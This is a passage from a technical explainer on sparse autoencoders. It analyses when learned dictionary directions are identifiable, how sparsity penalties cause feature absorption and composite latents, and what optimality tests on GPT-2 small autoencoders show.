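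In a finite sample the smallest ratio is never zero, so a tiny negative λ is always possible. But the range of possible negative values shrinks quickly as the sample grows. If both strengths are independent and uniform on (0, 1), the smallest ratio among n occurrences of the child is about 2/n, or 0.0002 for 10,000 occurrences.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on the concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) propose that a parent's latent should be at least as active as its child's, but only on average, because an image may clearly show a racket without showing whether the sport is tennis or squash. If the sources followed this rule on every input, λ could go down to −1. The rule doesn't set that limit when it holds only on average, because even a few inputs where the parent is nearly absent push the bound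 towards zero.

Between 0 and the lower limit, the parent's latent still fires on the child's inputs, but less strongly as the child gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, as opposed to hard absorption, where the parent's latent doesn't fire. An exact dictionary can show hard absorption on all of the child's inputs only if the ratio of the parent's strength to the child's is constant. Otherwise the parent's latent has to stay weakly active to account for the variation.

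A trained autoencoder can go somewhat beyond the exact limit, with a small reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues trained one with four latents on four perpendicular source directions in 50 dimensions, using an L1 penalty. The child always had strength 1, and its parent's strength varied. When the child was present, the parent's latent activated at 0.22, 0.12 and 0.00 for parent strengths of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75. The first two values fit λ = −0.78. The third would then be −0.03, but the ReLU replaces it with zero, which causes the slight error. The child's latent activated at about 1.27, which is the length of a_c + 0.78a_p, as expected if the decoder directions have unit length.

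Non-negativity sets no upper limit. At λ = 10, the capital direction in the example is (−10, 1), almost the reverse of "city". The city latent's activation on "Paris" is 11, nearly all of which the capital latent cancels. The inequality with the constant γ that Peng and colleagues impose on every dictionary excludes such extremes. With perpendicular source directions it becomes

|λ|/√(1 + λ²) ≤ 1 − γ².

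For γ = 0.5, λ can be at most about 1.13.

The freedom would disappear under a stronger assumption, that the ratio of true parent strength to true child strength comes arbitrarily close to zero. In a rival dictionary with λ > 0, the ratio of parent to child activation is s_p/s_c + λ, which never falls below λ, so the assumption rules out every positive λ. Non-negativity already rules out the negative ones. Geometrically, the inputs with a capital fill a wedge between a_city and a_capital, and the capital direction is the wedge's far edge. Peng and colleagues do not require rival dictionaries to meet this assumption, and they accept that directions are not strictly unique under nesting. The assumption would also be fragile in practice, because only inputs where the child is strong and the parent almost absent determine the far edge, and noise could easily move it.

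### When the child sometimes occurs alone

If a child occasionally appears without its parent, the rival dictionaries are no longer equivalent. The rival with λ = −δ cannot reconstruct an input equal to a_c exactly, because that would require an activation of −δ on the parent's latent, and activations cannot be negative.

Training may not remove that error. In another experiment with four sources, Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time, with all strengths equal to 1. The parent's latent activated at 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and at 0.67 when both occurred, which implies λ ≈ −0.33. When the child occurred alone, its latent activated at 0.95, and the reconstruction was about 0.90a_c + 0.30a_p instead of a_c. The squared error was therefore about 10% of the input's squared length. The data in this experiment are enough to distinguish the true direction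 from the other candidates, so the sparsity penalty is responsible for the wrong one.

### A parent that never occurs without a child

So far, the parent's direction has been fixed because the parent sometimes occurs alone. Tang and colleagues define a hierarchy in which it never does, because the parent is active exactly when at least one of its children is. Every dog in the data would then belong to one of a few breeds. Peng and colleagues make the stricter assumption that exactly one child is active whenever the parent is.

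Varying strengths can still determine the parent's direction in this case. Inputs with a husky have the form s_dog a_dog + s_husky a_husky, and they fill part of a plane as the ratio of the two strengths changes. Inputs with a collie fill part of another plane. If the three source directions are linearly independent, these planes meet only along a_dog. An exact dictionary with three latents needs two in each plane, so one latent must lie in both planes, and therefore along a_dog. A multiple of a_dog can still be added to each breed's direction. Peng and colleagues use such intersections to prove their theorem on hierarchies, although the theorem guarantees only the activation patterns.

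The argument fails if the ratios are fixed. Each plane then shrinks to a line, for example along a_dog + a_husky, and these lines meet only at zero. The parent's direction is undetermined because moving any vector from all of the breeds to the parent leaves these lines unchanged. A later section on composite latents covers this kind of shift.

### Two concepts that always occur together

If a parent has only one child and never occurs without it, the two always occur together. The tree and the sidewalk from the first section are an example of such a pair.

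If the strengths are locked in a fixed ratio, s_sidewalk = r·s_tree, then the pair contributes

s_tree(a_tree + r·a_sidewalk).

The data don't determine how to divide this sum. For any vector v, replacing a_tree with a_tree + v and a_sidewalk with a_sidewalk − v/r leaves the sum unchanged. Since v can point anywhere in the activation space, the data don't determine even the plane containing the two source directions. A dictionary with one latent for the pair reconstructs the data perfectly.

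If the ratio varies, the inputs spread out over a plane, which the data determine. Each concept now implies the other, so the identity applies in both directions. One can subtract a multiple of a_sidewalk from a_tree and a multiple of a_tree from a_sidewalk, which leaves two free numbers instead of the single λ of a nested pair. Counting active latents cannot distinguish the resulting dictionaries, because each uses two latents on the same inputs.

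Further assumptions about the strengths could separate the two directions. For example, if the strengths are independent and uniform on (0, 1) whenever the pair is present, the pair's contributions fill a parallelogram whose sides point along a_tree and a_sidewalk. Peng and colleagues remark that one cannot disentangle concepts that always occur together. This holds for methods that rely on supports, but not under every assumption about strengths.

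### What each kind of dependence leaves open

The table assumes non-negative strengths, linearly independent source directions and enough variation in the other concepts. It compares exact dictionaries that have one latent per source and use no more latents on an input than there are active sources. The first row relies on the theorems of the previous section, and the others on the arguments above. The order and scale of the latents are undetermined in every row.

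| Dependence between concepts | What the data fix | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Each sometimes occurs without the other | Both directions | Nothing else |
| Nested, and the parent sometimes occurs alone | The parent's direction, the plane of the pair, the child's activations | The multiple of the parent's direction in the child's |
| Chain of nested concepts, each sometimes present without the next | The first concept's direction, and the span of each later concept with its ancestors | One number for each pair of ancestor and descendant |
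| Parent always present with exactly one of several children, in varying ratios | The parent's direction, and its plane with each child | The multiple of the parent's direction in each child's |
| Parent always present with exactly one of several children, in fixed ratios | One combined direction for each child | The parent's direction, and with it each child's |
| Always together, in varying ratios | The plane of the pair | Both directions within the plane, unless the analyst assumes more about the strengths |
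| Always together, in a fixed ratio | One combined direction | Any division of it between the two concepts |

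## Which dictionary a sparsity penalty selects

The exact dictionaries in the previous section all reconstruct "Lyon" and "Paris" perfectly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish between these dictionaries. A sparsity penalty can, because they need different amounts of activation. For a nested pair, the absorbed dictionary has the lowest penalty. Training can therefore return the same dictionary every time without recovering the original sources.

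### The cost of a capital

Let a_city and a_capital be perpendicular unit vectors, and let every active source have strength 1. Under absorption of degree μ, the capital latent points along a_capital + μa_city, which is the dictionary with λ = −μ in the previous section's identity. This vector has length √(1 + μ²). A latent whose decoder direction has unit length must therefore activate at √(1 + μ²) on "Paris", and the city latent supplies the remaining 1 − μ. The L1 cost of "Paris" is

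1 − μ + √(1 + μ²).

| Degree of absorption μ | City activation | Capital activation | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The L1 penalty falls throughout the range from μ = 0 to μ = 1 because its slope, −1 + μ/√(1 + μ²), is always negative. L0 stays at 2 until absorption is complete and then drops to 1. Dictionaries on the other side of the family, with positive λ, have a higher L1 penalty than the true one (3.41 at λ = 1).

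Suppose, as before, that 4% of tokens are cities other than capitals and 1% are capitals. The average L1 penalty per token is 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.06 for the true dictionary and 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.41 ≈ 0.054 for the fully absorbed one, which is about 10% lower. Average L0 falls from 0.06 to 0.05.

Without a decoder bias, no exact dictionary of any width has a lower L1 penalty than the fully absorbed one. A sum of unit vectors with non-negative weights is never longer than the sum of the weights, so the penalty on an input is at least the length of its activation. That length is 1 for "Lyon" and √2 for "Paris", and the fully absorbed dictionary attains both minimums. Full absorption also lowers the penalty when the two directions are not perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is c, the penalty on "Paris" falls from 2 to √(2 + 2c), which is less than 2 unless the directions coincide.

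A weaker penalty selects the same dictionary. Every dictionary in the family has zero reconstruction error, so even a tiny penalty determines which one has the lowest loss.

Absorption can thus cause separate training runs to learn the same wrong dictionary. Peng and colleagues predict from their uniqueness theorem that autoencoders trained on different data will learn overlapping latents. But if capitals are cities in both datasets, the latents may also overlap because both autoencoders have absorbed the city direction into their capital latents.

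### A proof and a toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss for a nested pair with perpendicular directions and unit strengths. They compare the encoders and decoders from the previous section that differ only in δ, the degree of absorption. If p₁₁ is the probability that parent and child occur together and p₁₀ the probability that the parent occurs alone, the average L1 cost is

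p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

Its derivative is −p₁₁, so the cost falls as δ grows whenever the child ever occurs.

In their calculation, the sparsity penalty for an input with both concepts falls from 2 to 1, whereas in the calculation above it falls to 1.41. Their figure is lower because they let the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent's. With the lengths held at 1, as is usual with an L1 penalty, the penalty falls by about 0.59 instead of 1, but the conclusion still holds.

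Their main toy experiment shows that training can find this solution. It has the same four perpendicular sources and four latents as their experiments in the previous section, with every strength equal to 1. The first source was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained on 100 million activations under two conditions:

- *Independent sources.* Each latent matched one source, in both its encoder and its decoder.
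- *Nested sources.* The second source could occur only with the first, though still on 5% of inputs. The first latent's decoder direction still matched the parent, but its encoder had gained a negative weight on the child's direction, so the latent was silent whenever the child was present. The second latent's decoder direction had become a mixture of parent and child.

In the nested condition, the two latents for the independent sources remained correct, and the errors were confined to the nested pair, as one would expect from the identity.

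Full absorption lowers the average L1 norm in this experiment by 0.05 × 0.59 ≈ 0.03. The penalty's coefficient was 0.00003, so absorption reduced the loss by only about 0.0000009. No increase in reconstruction error offset this reduction.

### Varying strengths and occasional exceptions

When the parent's strength varies, its latent stays weakly active on the child's inputs, as in the previous section. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, and it still gives a lower sparsity penalty than keeping the two concepts separate.

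A child that sometimes occurs alone does create a reconstruction error that opposes absorption. Take "rain" and "umbrella", and let q be the fraction of umbrella texts that don't mention rain. Absorbing the rain direction into the umbrella latent saves activation on most umbrella texts, but it leaves a squared error of μ²/(1 + μ²) on each text with an umbrella and no rain. If training minimises the squared error plus 2β times L1, and the activations are the best possible for each input, the two effects balance at about

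μ ≈ β(1 − q)/q

as long as the result is small. With q = 1% and β = 0.001, the best μ is about 0.09, so the umbrella latent tilts slightly towards rain. With β = 0.01 the approximation breaks down, and full absorption has the lowest loss.

The data identify the umbrella direction whether the concepts are correlated or strictly nested. The strength of the penalty and the number of exceptions in the training data matter for correlated concepts in a way they don't for strictly nested ones.

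### Limiting the number of active latents

TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but absorption can still reduce their reconstruction error. If "Paris" uses one latent instead of two, the spare latent can reconstruct something else.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so that k limits the average number of active latents. They used 12 perpendicular sources. The parent was active on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of the inputs where the parent was active, and each of the other ten on 15% of all inputs. With k = 2, the autoencoder learned a clear absorption pattern.

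An input has 0.4 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14 active sources on average, so the true dictionary exceeds the limit. Full absorption removes the parent's latent from the inputs that contain the child, which lowers the average to 1.9 and brings the dictionary within the limit.

When several children of one parent are active together, an L0 penalty can instead remove the children's latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a model in which each active child adds v + αrᵢ to the activation. Here v is a unit vector shared by the whole family, and the rᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to v and to each other. Suppose that k children are active and that each active latent costs ρ. One latent per child costs kρ and leaves no error. A single latent for the family costs ρ but leaves a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

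ρ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

For three active children and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.375. When only one child is active, no penalty is large enough. This is consistent with the "Paris" example, where the capital latent still fires and the city latent stops firing.

Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for the loss of the children's latents, which is nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues describe. Readers comparing claims about absorption therefore need to check which concept has lost its latent. The formula compares only two pure strategies. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on this model, the switch came within one unit of the predicted k in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept a family latent alongside latents for individual children.

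### Sharing weights between encoder and decoder

Absorption requires an encoder that differs from the decoder. In the absorbed dictionary, the city latent has decoder direction a_city but encoder vector a_city − a_capital, so it does not activate on "Paris".

With tied weights, the encoder has to use the decoder directions themselves, so the city latent can't switch off on "Paris". It activates at 1 and the capital latent at √2. The reconstruction is then 2a_city + a_capital, which contains a_city twice instead of once. The true dictionary has no such error. In the toy setting with four perpendicular sources, an autoencoder with tied weights recovers all four directions. It also recovers the source directions when ten sources share nine dimensions, though some reconstruction error remains because the directions overlap.

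However, tied weights favour perpendicular directions, so they can't be relied on to identify the true dictionary. If the true city and capital directions have a cosine similarity of c, the dictionary with λ = c replaces the capital direction with a_capital − c·a_city, which is perpendicular to a_city. A tied encoder reconstructs both tokens exactly with this dictionary and makes errors with the true one. Tying the weights works in the toy setting because the sources there are perpendicular or nearly so.

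### Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents

Dorrell asks what must hold in any dictionary that is optimal under an L1 penalty, whatever process generated the data. The objective is the squared error plus 2β times the L1 penalty, with non-negative activations and unit-length decoder directions. There is no encoder, so the activations can take their best values for each input.

Let f̄ⱼ be the average activation of latent j, and θᵢⱼ the angle between the decoder directions of latents i and j. At an optimum, every latent i satisfies

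(1 − cos θᵢ₁, …, 1 − cos θᵢₘ) ∈ Conv{ (f₁(x)/f̄₁, …, fₘ(x)/f̄ₘ) : fᵢ(x) = 0 }.

Conv is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the listed points. Each point here comes from an input on which latent i is off, and lists every other latent's activation divided by its overall average. Some weighted average of these points must match the angles between latent i and the other latents.

For two latents, one can derive the main part of the condition from a small change to the dictionary:

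1. Subtract ηfⱼ from the activation of latent i on every input, for a small positive η, and add ηdᵢ to the direction dⱼ. The reconstruction stays the same, because the two changes cancel.
2. The average activation of latent i falls by ηf̄ⱼ.
3. The direction dⱼ + ηdᵢ has a length of about 1 + η cos θᵢⱼ. After rescaling it to unit length, the average activation of latent j rises by about ηf̄ⱼ cos θᵢⱼ.
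4. The net saving is ηf̄ⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ), which is positive unless the directions coincide.

The obstacle is that activations can't be negative. If latent j is ever active while latent i is off, the subtraction in step 1 gives latent i a negative activation there. To repair this, one has to raise latent i's activation on all inputs by η times the largest such value of fⱼ and cancel the effect with the decoder's bias. The change fails to lower the cost only if this repair uses up the whole saving:

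f̄ⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ) ≤ max{ fⱼ(x) : fᵢ(x) = 0 }.

The reverse change gives a lower limit, which matters only for latents that are never off together.

Let i be a city latent and j a capital latent, and suppose that they follow their sources. The capital latent is then off whenever the city latent is off, so the right-hand side is zero and the inequality requires cos θᵢⱼ = 1. Unless the two directions coincide, the pair is not optimal, and steps 1 to 4 improve it by shrinking the city latent's activation on capitals and adding a city component to the capital latent's direction. This is absorption, now derived without assuming perpendicular directions or fixed strengths.

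The argument shows that an improvement exists, but not how large it is. The subtraction can continue without reconstruction error only until the city latent reaches zero on some capital. If a few inputs combine a strong child with a very weak parent, as Peng and colleagues assume, that point comes almost immediately. Further absorption then lowers the total loss only if it reduces the sparsity penalty by more than it adds in reconstruction error.

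### Two ways to make nested latents stable

Dorrell's condition explains splitting and absorption together. Both replace nested latents with mutually exclusive ones.

In splitting, separate latents for geometry, topology and other branches replace a broad latent for mathematics. Each branch can be active while the others are off, so the obstacle in the derivation applies again and the dictionary is stable. In absorption, the broad latent remains but fires only on cases the narrow latents don't cover. For example, a city latent becomes a latent for cities that are not capitals. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

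The absorbed dictionary for "Lyon" and "Paris" passes easily. Its two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so 1 − cos θ is 0.29. The capital latent's activation ranges from zero to 100 times its average on inputs where the city latent is off, and the city latent's ranges from zero to 25 times its average on inputs where the capital latent is off. Both ranges include 0.29.

For more than two mutually exclusive categories, Dorrell gives an exact rule. If category j occurs with probability qⱼ and some inputs belong to no category, one latent per category is stable when, for every i,

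Σⱼ≠ᵢ qⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ) ≤ 1.

Perpendicular directions always satisfy this condition, because the probabilities add up to less than 1. Directions that point away from each other make the condition harder to satisfy, but it holds for any set of directions if at least half of the inputs contain none of the categories. A dictionary that has split "dog" into breeds would satisfy it in ordinary text, where most tokens have nothing to do with dogs.

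### Ranges matter more than independence

Independent latents with perpendicular directions also satisfy the condition. The condition then requires a weighted average in which every other latent has exactly its usual mean activation. Because the latents are independent, the plain average over the inputs with latent i off has this property.

The condition is much weaker than independence. It holds if, while any one latent is off, the others still reach the extremes of their usual ranges, however rarely. Dorrell calls a property of this kind range independence.

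In the second section's examples, "rain" and "umbrella" are almost as strongly correlated as the nested pair, "city" and "capital", but only "rain" and "umbrella" pass. They pass because the umbrella source has its full strength, 100 times its average, in the few texts that mention an umbrella without rain. One such text would be enough for the pair to pass.

In a small experiment, Dorrell trained dictionaries with two latents on three kinds of sources, varying the angle between the source directions. The sources were independent, correlated but sometimes active separately, or never off together. The latents mixed the sources substantially only where the condition predicted mixing.

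The condition doesn't depend on β, so one exception satisfies it even when the penalty is strong enough to make full absorption the optimum, as calculated above. The absorbed version of "rain" and "umbrella" also passes. The condition can therefore rule out a dictionary as an optimum, but it can't distinguish the sources from other dictionaries that pass.

### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

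A second condition concerns the residual, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Suppose that the residual contains a pattern along a unit vector u. Let r(x) be its strength on each input minus its average, and σ² its variance. Dorrell shows that every latent i must satisfy

−cos(dᵢ, u) ∈ β Conv{ r(x)/σ² : fᵢ(x) = 0 }.

A dictionary can therefore omit a concept that varies widely while each latent is off. A larger β makes this easier, because adding the missing pattern to an existing latent would increase the L1 penalty more than it reduces the error.

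Nesting is again a problem when a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors. The labrador pattern doesn't vary while the dog latent is off, so the hull shrinks to a single point. The dog latent's direction then has to include some of the labrador direction, even if the two source directions are perpendicular.

For "city" and "capital", with a single latent and a negligible penalty, the direction with the least squared error is approximately a_city + 0.24a_capital. An analyst would label this latent "city", even though it includes part of the capital direction. This is an example of hedging, which comes from having too few latents. Here the parent's direction is wrong, whereas absorption leaves the parent's direction intact and changes the child's.

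Dorrell gives an example of a looser hierarchy, in which the concept "yellow" reaches full strength only in daytime and is weak otherwise. An optimal dictionary with a daytime latent can leave "yellow" in the residual unless the directions for "yellow" and daytime point away from each other.

### Tests on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the conditions on existing autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The main autoencoder has 24,576 latents and takes the activations entering layer 8 as input. It suits the theory well because its developers trained it with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder directions. They trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

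On about 65,000 tokens from the same collection, roughly 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. Dorrell checked all 14 million ordered pairs of these latents and found no violations. There were also none when rarer latents were included, which raised the number of pairs to 77 million, or in a partial search of larger sets of up to 100 latents.

To find out whether the test could fail at all, Dorrell applied the same autoencoder, unchanged, to other layers.

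| Layer | Share of variance not reconstructed | Pairs that violate the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Every violation was a strict hierarchy, in which one latent (the child) never fired without another (the parent). At layer 6, a single latent was the parent in 18 of the 22 pairs. It fired on all of the first 40 tokens of a text, so every latent active only near the start of a text became its child. At layer 8, it fires on only some of those tokens.

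Changing the dataset had similar effects. Violations appeared on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code, but not on English Wikipedia or two other large collections of mostly English text. One latent responds to occasional French words in English text, but on French Wikipedia it fires so widely that a latent for words like "as" never fires without it. These hierarchies are not in the training data, so they are better evidence of a latent firing too widely on unfamiliar input than of nested concepts.

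The residual condition gave a similar result. For each autoencoder, Dorrell computed the smallest β that would satisfy the condition and divided it by the β used in training, so a value above 1 is a violation. The values were between 0.19 and 0.35 on OpenWebText and Wikipedia in all three languages. On code they reached 1.9, mainly because of latents that respond to spaces and formatting.

The test appears to be specific but not sensitive. At layers 7 and 9 the autoencoder leaves about twice as much variance unexplained as at layer 8, yet no pair fails. A pair can pass because of a single token where the child is active and the parent is off, and even a nearly perfect hierarchy will usually have one such token among 65,000. The lack of failures on OpenWebText is consistent with a dictionary close to its optimum, but we would expect the same result whether the latents had absorbed their parents'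 directions or the underlying concepts had never been nested.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe ideal activations. A latent's ideal activation depends on which other latents are active, because overlapping latents must inhibit one another. A standard encoder computes each latent separately, in one pass, so it gives the ideal activations only when the decoder directions are perpendicular and in a few other cases.

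How much this matters depends on how crowded the space is. Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular sources in 50 dimensions, and training produced the absorbed solution. Plascencia used 256 sources in 64 dimensions, with up to eight active on a typical input, and none of the 200 runs in the first section merged a parent with its child. Another 3,300 runs, which used a faster training method and covered 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and width, also produced no such mergers.

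The penalty did not produce sparse activations. In the original 200 runs, between 23% and 48% of the latents were active on an average input, compared with 2% to 3% of the sources. Doubling the training length in one setting made almost no difference. The proportion of nested pairs also made little difference. At best, 4.6% of the sources had a matching latent without nesting, and 4.5% did when every source belonged to a nested pair. The nested children in Plascencia's experiment were also much rarer than the other sources, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nesting.

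Absorption can also arise without a sparsity penalty. Tang and colleagues prove that when the objective contains only reconstruction error, hierarchical concepts can produce absorption patterns at partial minima. Training can get stuck at this kind of point in the first section's example with two latents.

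## Deciding whether a latent is one concept or a combination

An absorbed dictionary needs no more latents than the true one. When a dictionary has spare latents, a sparsity penalty can also favour composite latents, which merge concepts that aren't nested, such as a colour and a shape. A composite latent can have a clear label, like "blue square", and fire on exactly the inputs that fit it, so a clear label doesn't show whether the network represents blue squares as one concept or two.

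### Six latents or nine

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Every input shows one coloured shape. A small dictionary can have six factor latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine composite latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates one.

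Suppose the six source directions are perpendicular unit vectors and every active source has strength 1. The activation for a blue square is a_blue + a_square, which has length √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly, but their sparsity penalties differ. The table also gives the general case of k attributes with n possible values each.

| Dictionary | Width | L0 | L1 | Width for k attributes | L0 | L1 |
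|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor latents | 6 | 2 | 2 | kn | k | k |
| Composite latents | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | nᵏ | 1 | √k |

With five attributes of ten values each, the factor dictionary needs 50 latents and the composite dictionary needs 100,000. Each composite latent also becomes less useful as the number of combinations grows. If all combinations are equally common, adding a "blue square" latent to the six factor latents lowers L1 by 0.59 on a ninth of the inputs. With five attributes, a composite latent lowers L1 by 2.76, but only on one input in 100,000. A penalty therefore favours composite latents mainly for common combinations, and only when the extra latents would not be more useful for something else.

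### The shift between colours and shapes

A dictionary with exactly six latents can still have the wrong directions. If every input has one colour and one shape at fixed strength, then for any vector v,

a_colour + a_shape = (a_colour + v) + (a_shape − v).

Adding any vector v to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every activation unchanged. If each latent always activates at 1, this is the only way to change the directions without changing the activations. If directions a′ also reproduce all nine activations, then a′_colour − a_colour = a_shape − a′_shape for every colour-shape pair. The left side does not depend on the shape and the right side does not depend on the colour, so both sides equal the same vector v for every pair.

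*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera et al., 2023) studies such sums in models that embed both images and text. It shows that the nine vectors span at most five dimensions, one for the average and two for each attribute. Six independent source directions would span six, at least one more than the data do. The decomposition becomes unique if one adds a separate vector for the average and requires the colour vectors to sum to zero, and the shape vectors to do the same. Each colour vector then describes a colour only relative to the other colours.

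The data do identify differences within each set, such as a_blue − a_red. An analyst can therefore turn a blue square into a red one by adding a_red − a_blue, whatever v is. But removing the colour means subtracting a_blue, and the result depends on v. The cosine similarity between two colour latents also depends on v.

Combinations missing from the data can sometimes be predicted. If the data contain blue circles, red circles and red squares, the activation for a blue square is blue circle + red square − red circle. Any vector v added to the colour directions and subtracted from the shape directions cancels out. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove a similar result for images built as sums of objects, where each object's image is a nonlinear function of its own variables. Even if the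 variables are dependent, their method recovers each object's part of the image up to a constant, and the constants add up to zero. In one experiment, the training images showed two balls but never both in the upper half. On images with both balls there, the learned variables matched the true heights with an average score of 89.5 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for a non-additive decoder. The theorem excludes linear decoders, so it doesn't remove the ambiguities of a sparse dictionary.

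An L1 penalty selects a value of v, but the wrong one. For the coloured shapes, L1 is lowest when v is one sixth of the sum of the shape directions minus one sixth of the sum of the colour directions. This v lowers L1 from 2 to 1.83, but it also adds some of every shape to the "blue" direction. If the decoder's bias can hold the average activation, the centred directions lower L1 further, to 1.63.

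### What removes the shift

Inputs that show a colour alone restrict v. Suppose some inputs are red with no shape, and the dictionary must represent each of them with one latent. If latents always activate at 1, the red latent must equal a_red, so v is zero and all six directions are identified. If activations may vary, v can still be a multiple of a_red, because a change in the red latent's activation can compensate for it. Inputs that show a second colour alone rule this out, because v would have to be a multiple of both colour directions.

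It also helps if the concepts' strengths vary freely. Red circles and red squares then fill parts of two planes that meet only along a_red, as with the dog breeds earlier. A dictionary that reconstructs every input exactly, using six latents with two active per input, must therefore have the right directions.

A wider dictionary can still add composite latents when the factors vary in strength. For example, a blue square might have blue at strength 0.8 and square at strength 0.5. Representing it with the two factor latents gives an L1 penalty of 1.3. If a "blue square" latent instead supplies 0.5 of each factor, its penalty is 0.71, and the blue latent adds 0.3 for the remaining blue. The total is 1.01, with no reconstruction error and the same number of active latents.

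### Common combinations can displace rare concepts

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, described how composite latents can leave a dictionary of limited width without a latent for another concept. Suppose a network has three concepts, two of them common and often present together, and a dictionary has three latents. Ideally, each concept would get its own latent. The dictionary could instead have one latent for the first concept alone, one for the second alone and one for the two together. It would then reconstruct the third concept badly, but would need less total activation whenever the first two occur together.

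Suppose the objective is the previous section's squared error plus 2β times L1, the directions are perpendicular, all strengths are 1, and the third concept always occurs alone. For β = 0.01, the competing dictionary has the lower loss if the third concept is at least 84 times rarer than the pair. For β = 0.1, about eight times rarer is enough. Word frequencies in ordinary text differ by much more than that.

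A wider dictionary doesn't necessarily help. If the first two concepts occur in many different proportions, the new latents can represent those proportions instead of the third concept.

Till used this argument to reinterpret splitting. Bricken and colleagues had found latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing, with more specific versions in wider dictionaries. They suggested that the network might contain many such specific concepts. Till proposed that the network may instead represent "the" and "mathematical prose" separately, and that wider dictionaries have room for more combinations. One could test this by checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is close to the sum of the directions for "the" and "mathematical prose".

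Till also proposed a penalty on the cosine similarities between decoder directions. In a reader's quick trial with 8,192 latents, such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828. This result does not show that the resulting latents are single concepts.

### Experiments with two pairs of sources

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on a minimal case. They used two pairs of sources, with one source from each pair active on every input and all four combinations equally common. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, placing the first pair at opposite ends of one axis and the second pair at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. If the sources point east, west, north and south, their combinations point northeast, northwest, southeast and southwest.

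They trained sparse autoencoders on these two-dimensional activations under three conditions:

- *Equal strengths.* The two active sources always had the same strength as each other. The autoencoders strongly preferred the diagonal directions. In the main set of five runs, only one run found even a single source direction.
- *Independent strengths.* The autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly, at almost every learning rate and penalty tested.
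- *Mostly single sources.* On 75% of inputs, only one source was active. More runs found the source directions, but others still learned combinations, with no clear dependence on the training settings.

The experiment is unusually favourable to composite latents because two sets of two give four sources and four combinations, so composites need no extra width. With larger sets, the combinations outnumber the sources, and Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the sources when each combination is rare.

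The penalty explains the first result. When both sources have strength 1, a northeast input has a penalty of 2 with the compass directions and 1.41 with the diagonals. The penalty doesn't fully explain the third result. When 75% of inputs have a single source, the average penalty is 1.25 with the compass directions and still 1.41 with the diagonals, so the objective favours the correct dictionary. But training can get stuck at the diagonal dictionary because any small rotation of it raises the penalty, so the composites in that condition are a failure of optimisation rather than of the objective.

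Till's penalty on similar directions didn't help either. The four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four compass directions, so the penalty is the same for both sets. A version based on absolute similarities made some latents collapse onto the same direction.

In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that the autoencoders had not failed. The plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, someone could have generated the same activations from a different pair, and the autoencoder has no information about which pair the experimenters chose. Anders agreed that another basis could produce the data, but replied that the same behavior would be a problem in a language model. If a dictionary had latents only for "the" in context A, "the" in context B and so on, it would be unclear how to recover "the" itself.

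How well the objection holds depends on which of the three conditions applies. It is correct when the strengths are equal, because all of the activations lie on the two diagonals and four sources that each occur alone would generate exactly the same data. When the strengths are independent and uniform, the activations fill a square. Counting active latents can't distinguish the axes, but an analyst who assumes independence can identify the sides of the square, as in the section on identification theorems. When most inputs have a single source, 75% of the activations lie exactly on the compass directions. A dictionary with those directions needs one latent for each of these activations, while the diagonal dictionary needs two, so the data favour the original sources.

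### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

Leask and colleagues looked for composites in autoencoders trained on real language models. They asked whether a dictionary could supply canonical units, which are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts). They trained eight autoencoders, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and also used two existing ones for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model.

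Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one:

1. Add a single latent from the wider dictionary. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the narrower dictionary lacked. They call such latents novel.
2. If the reconstruction gets worse, the narrower dictionary already represents that information, and the stitched dictionary now counts it twice. They call these reconstruction latents.
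3. Swap each group of reconstruction latents for the similar latents in the narrower dictionary, so that nothing is counted twice.

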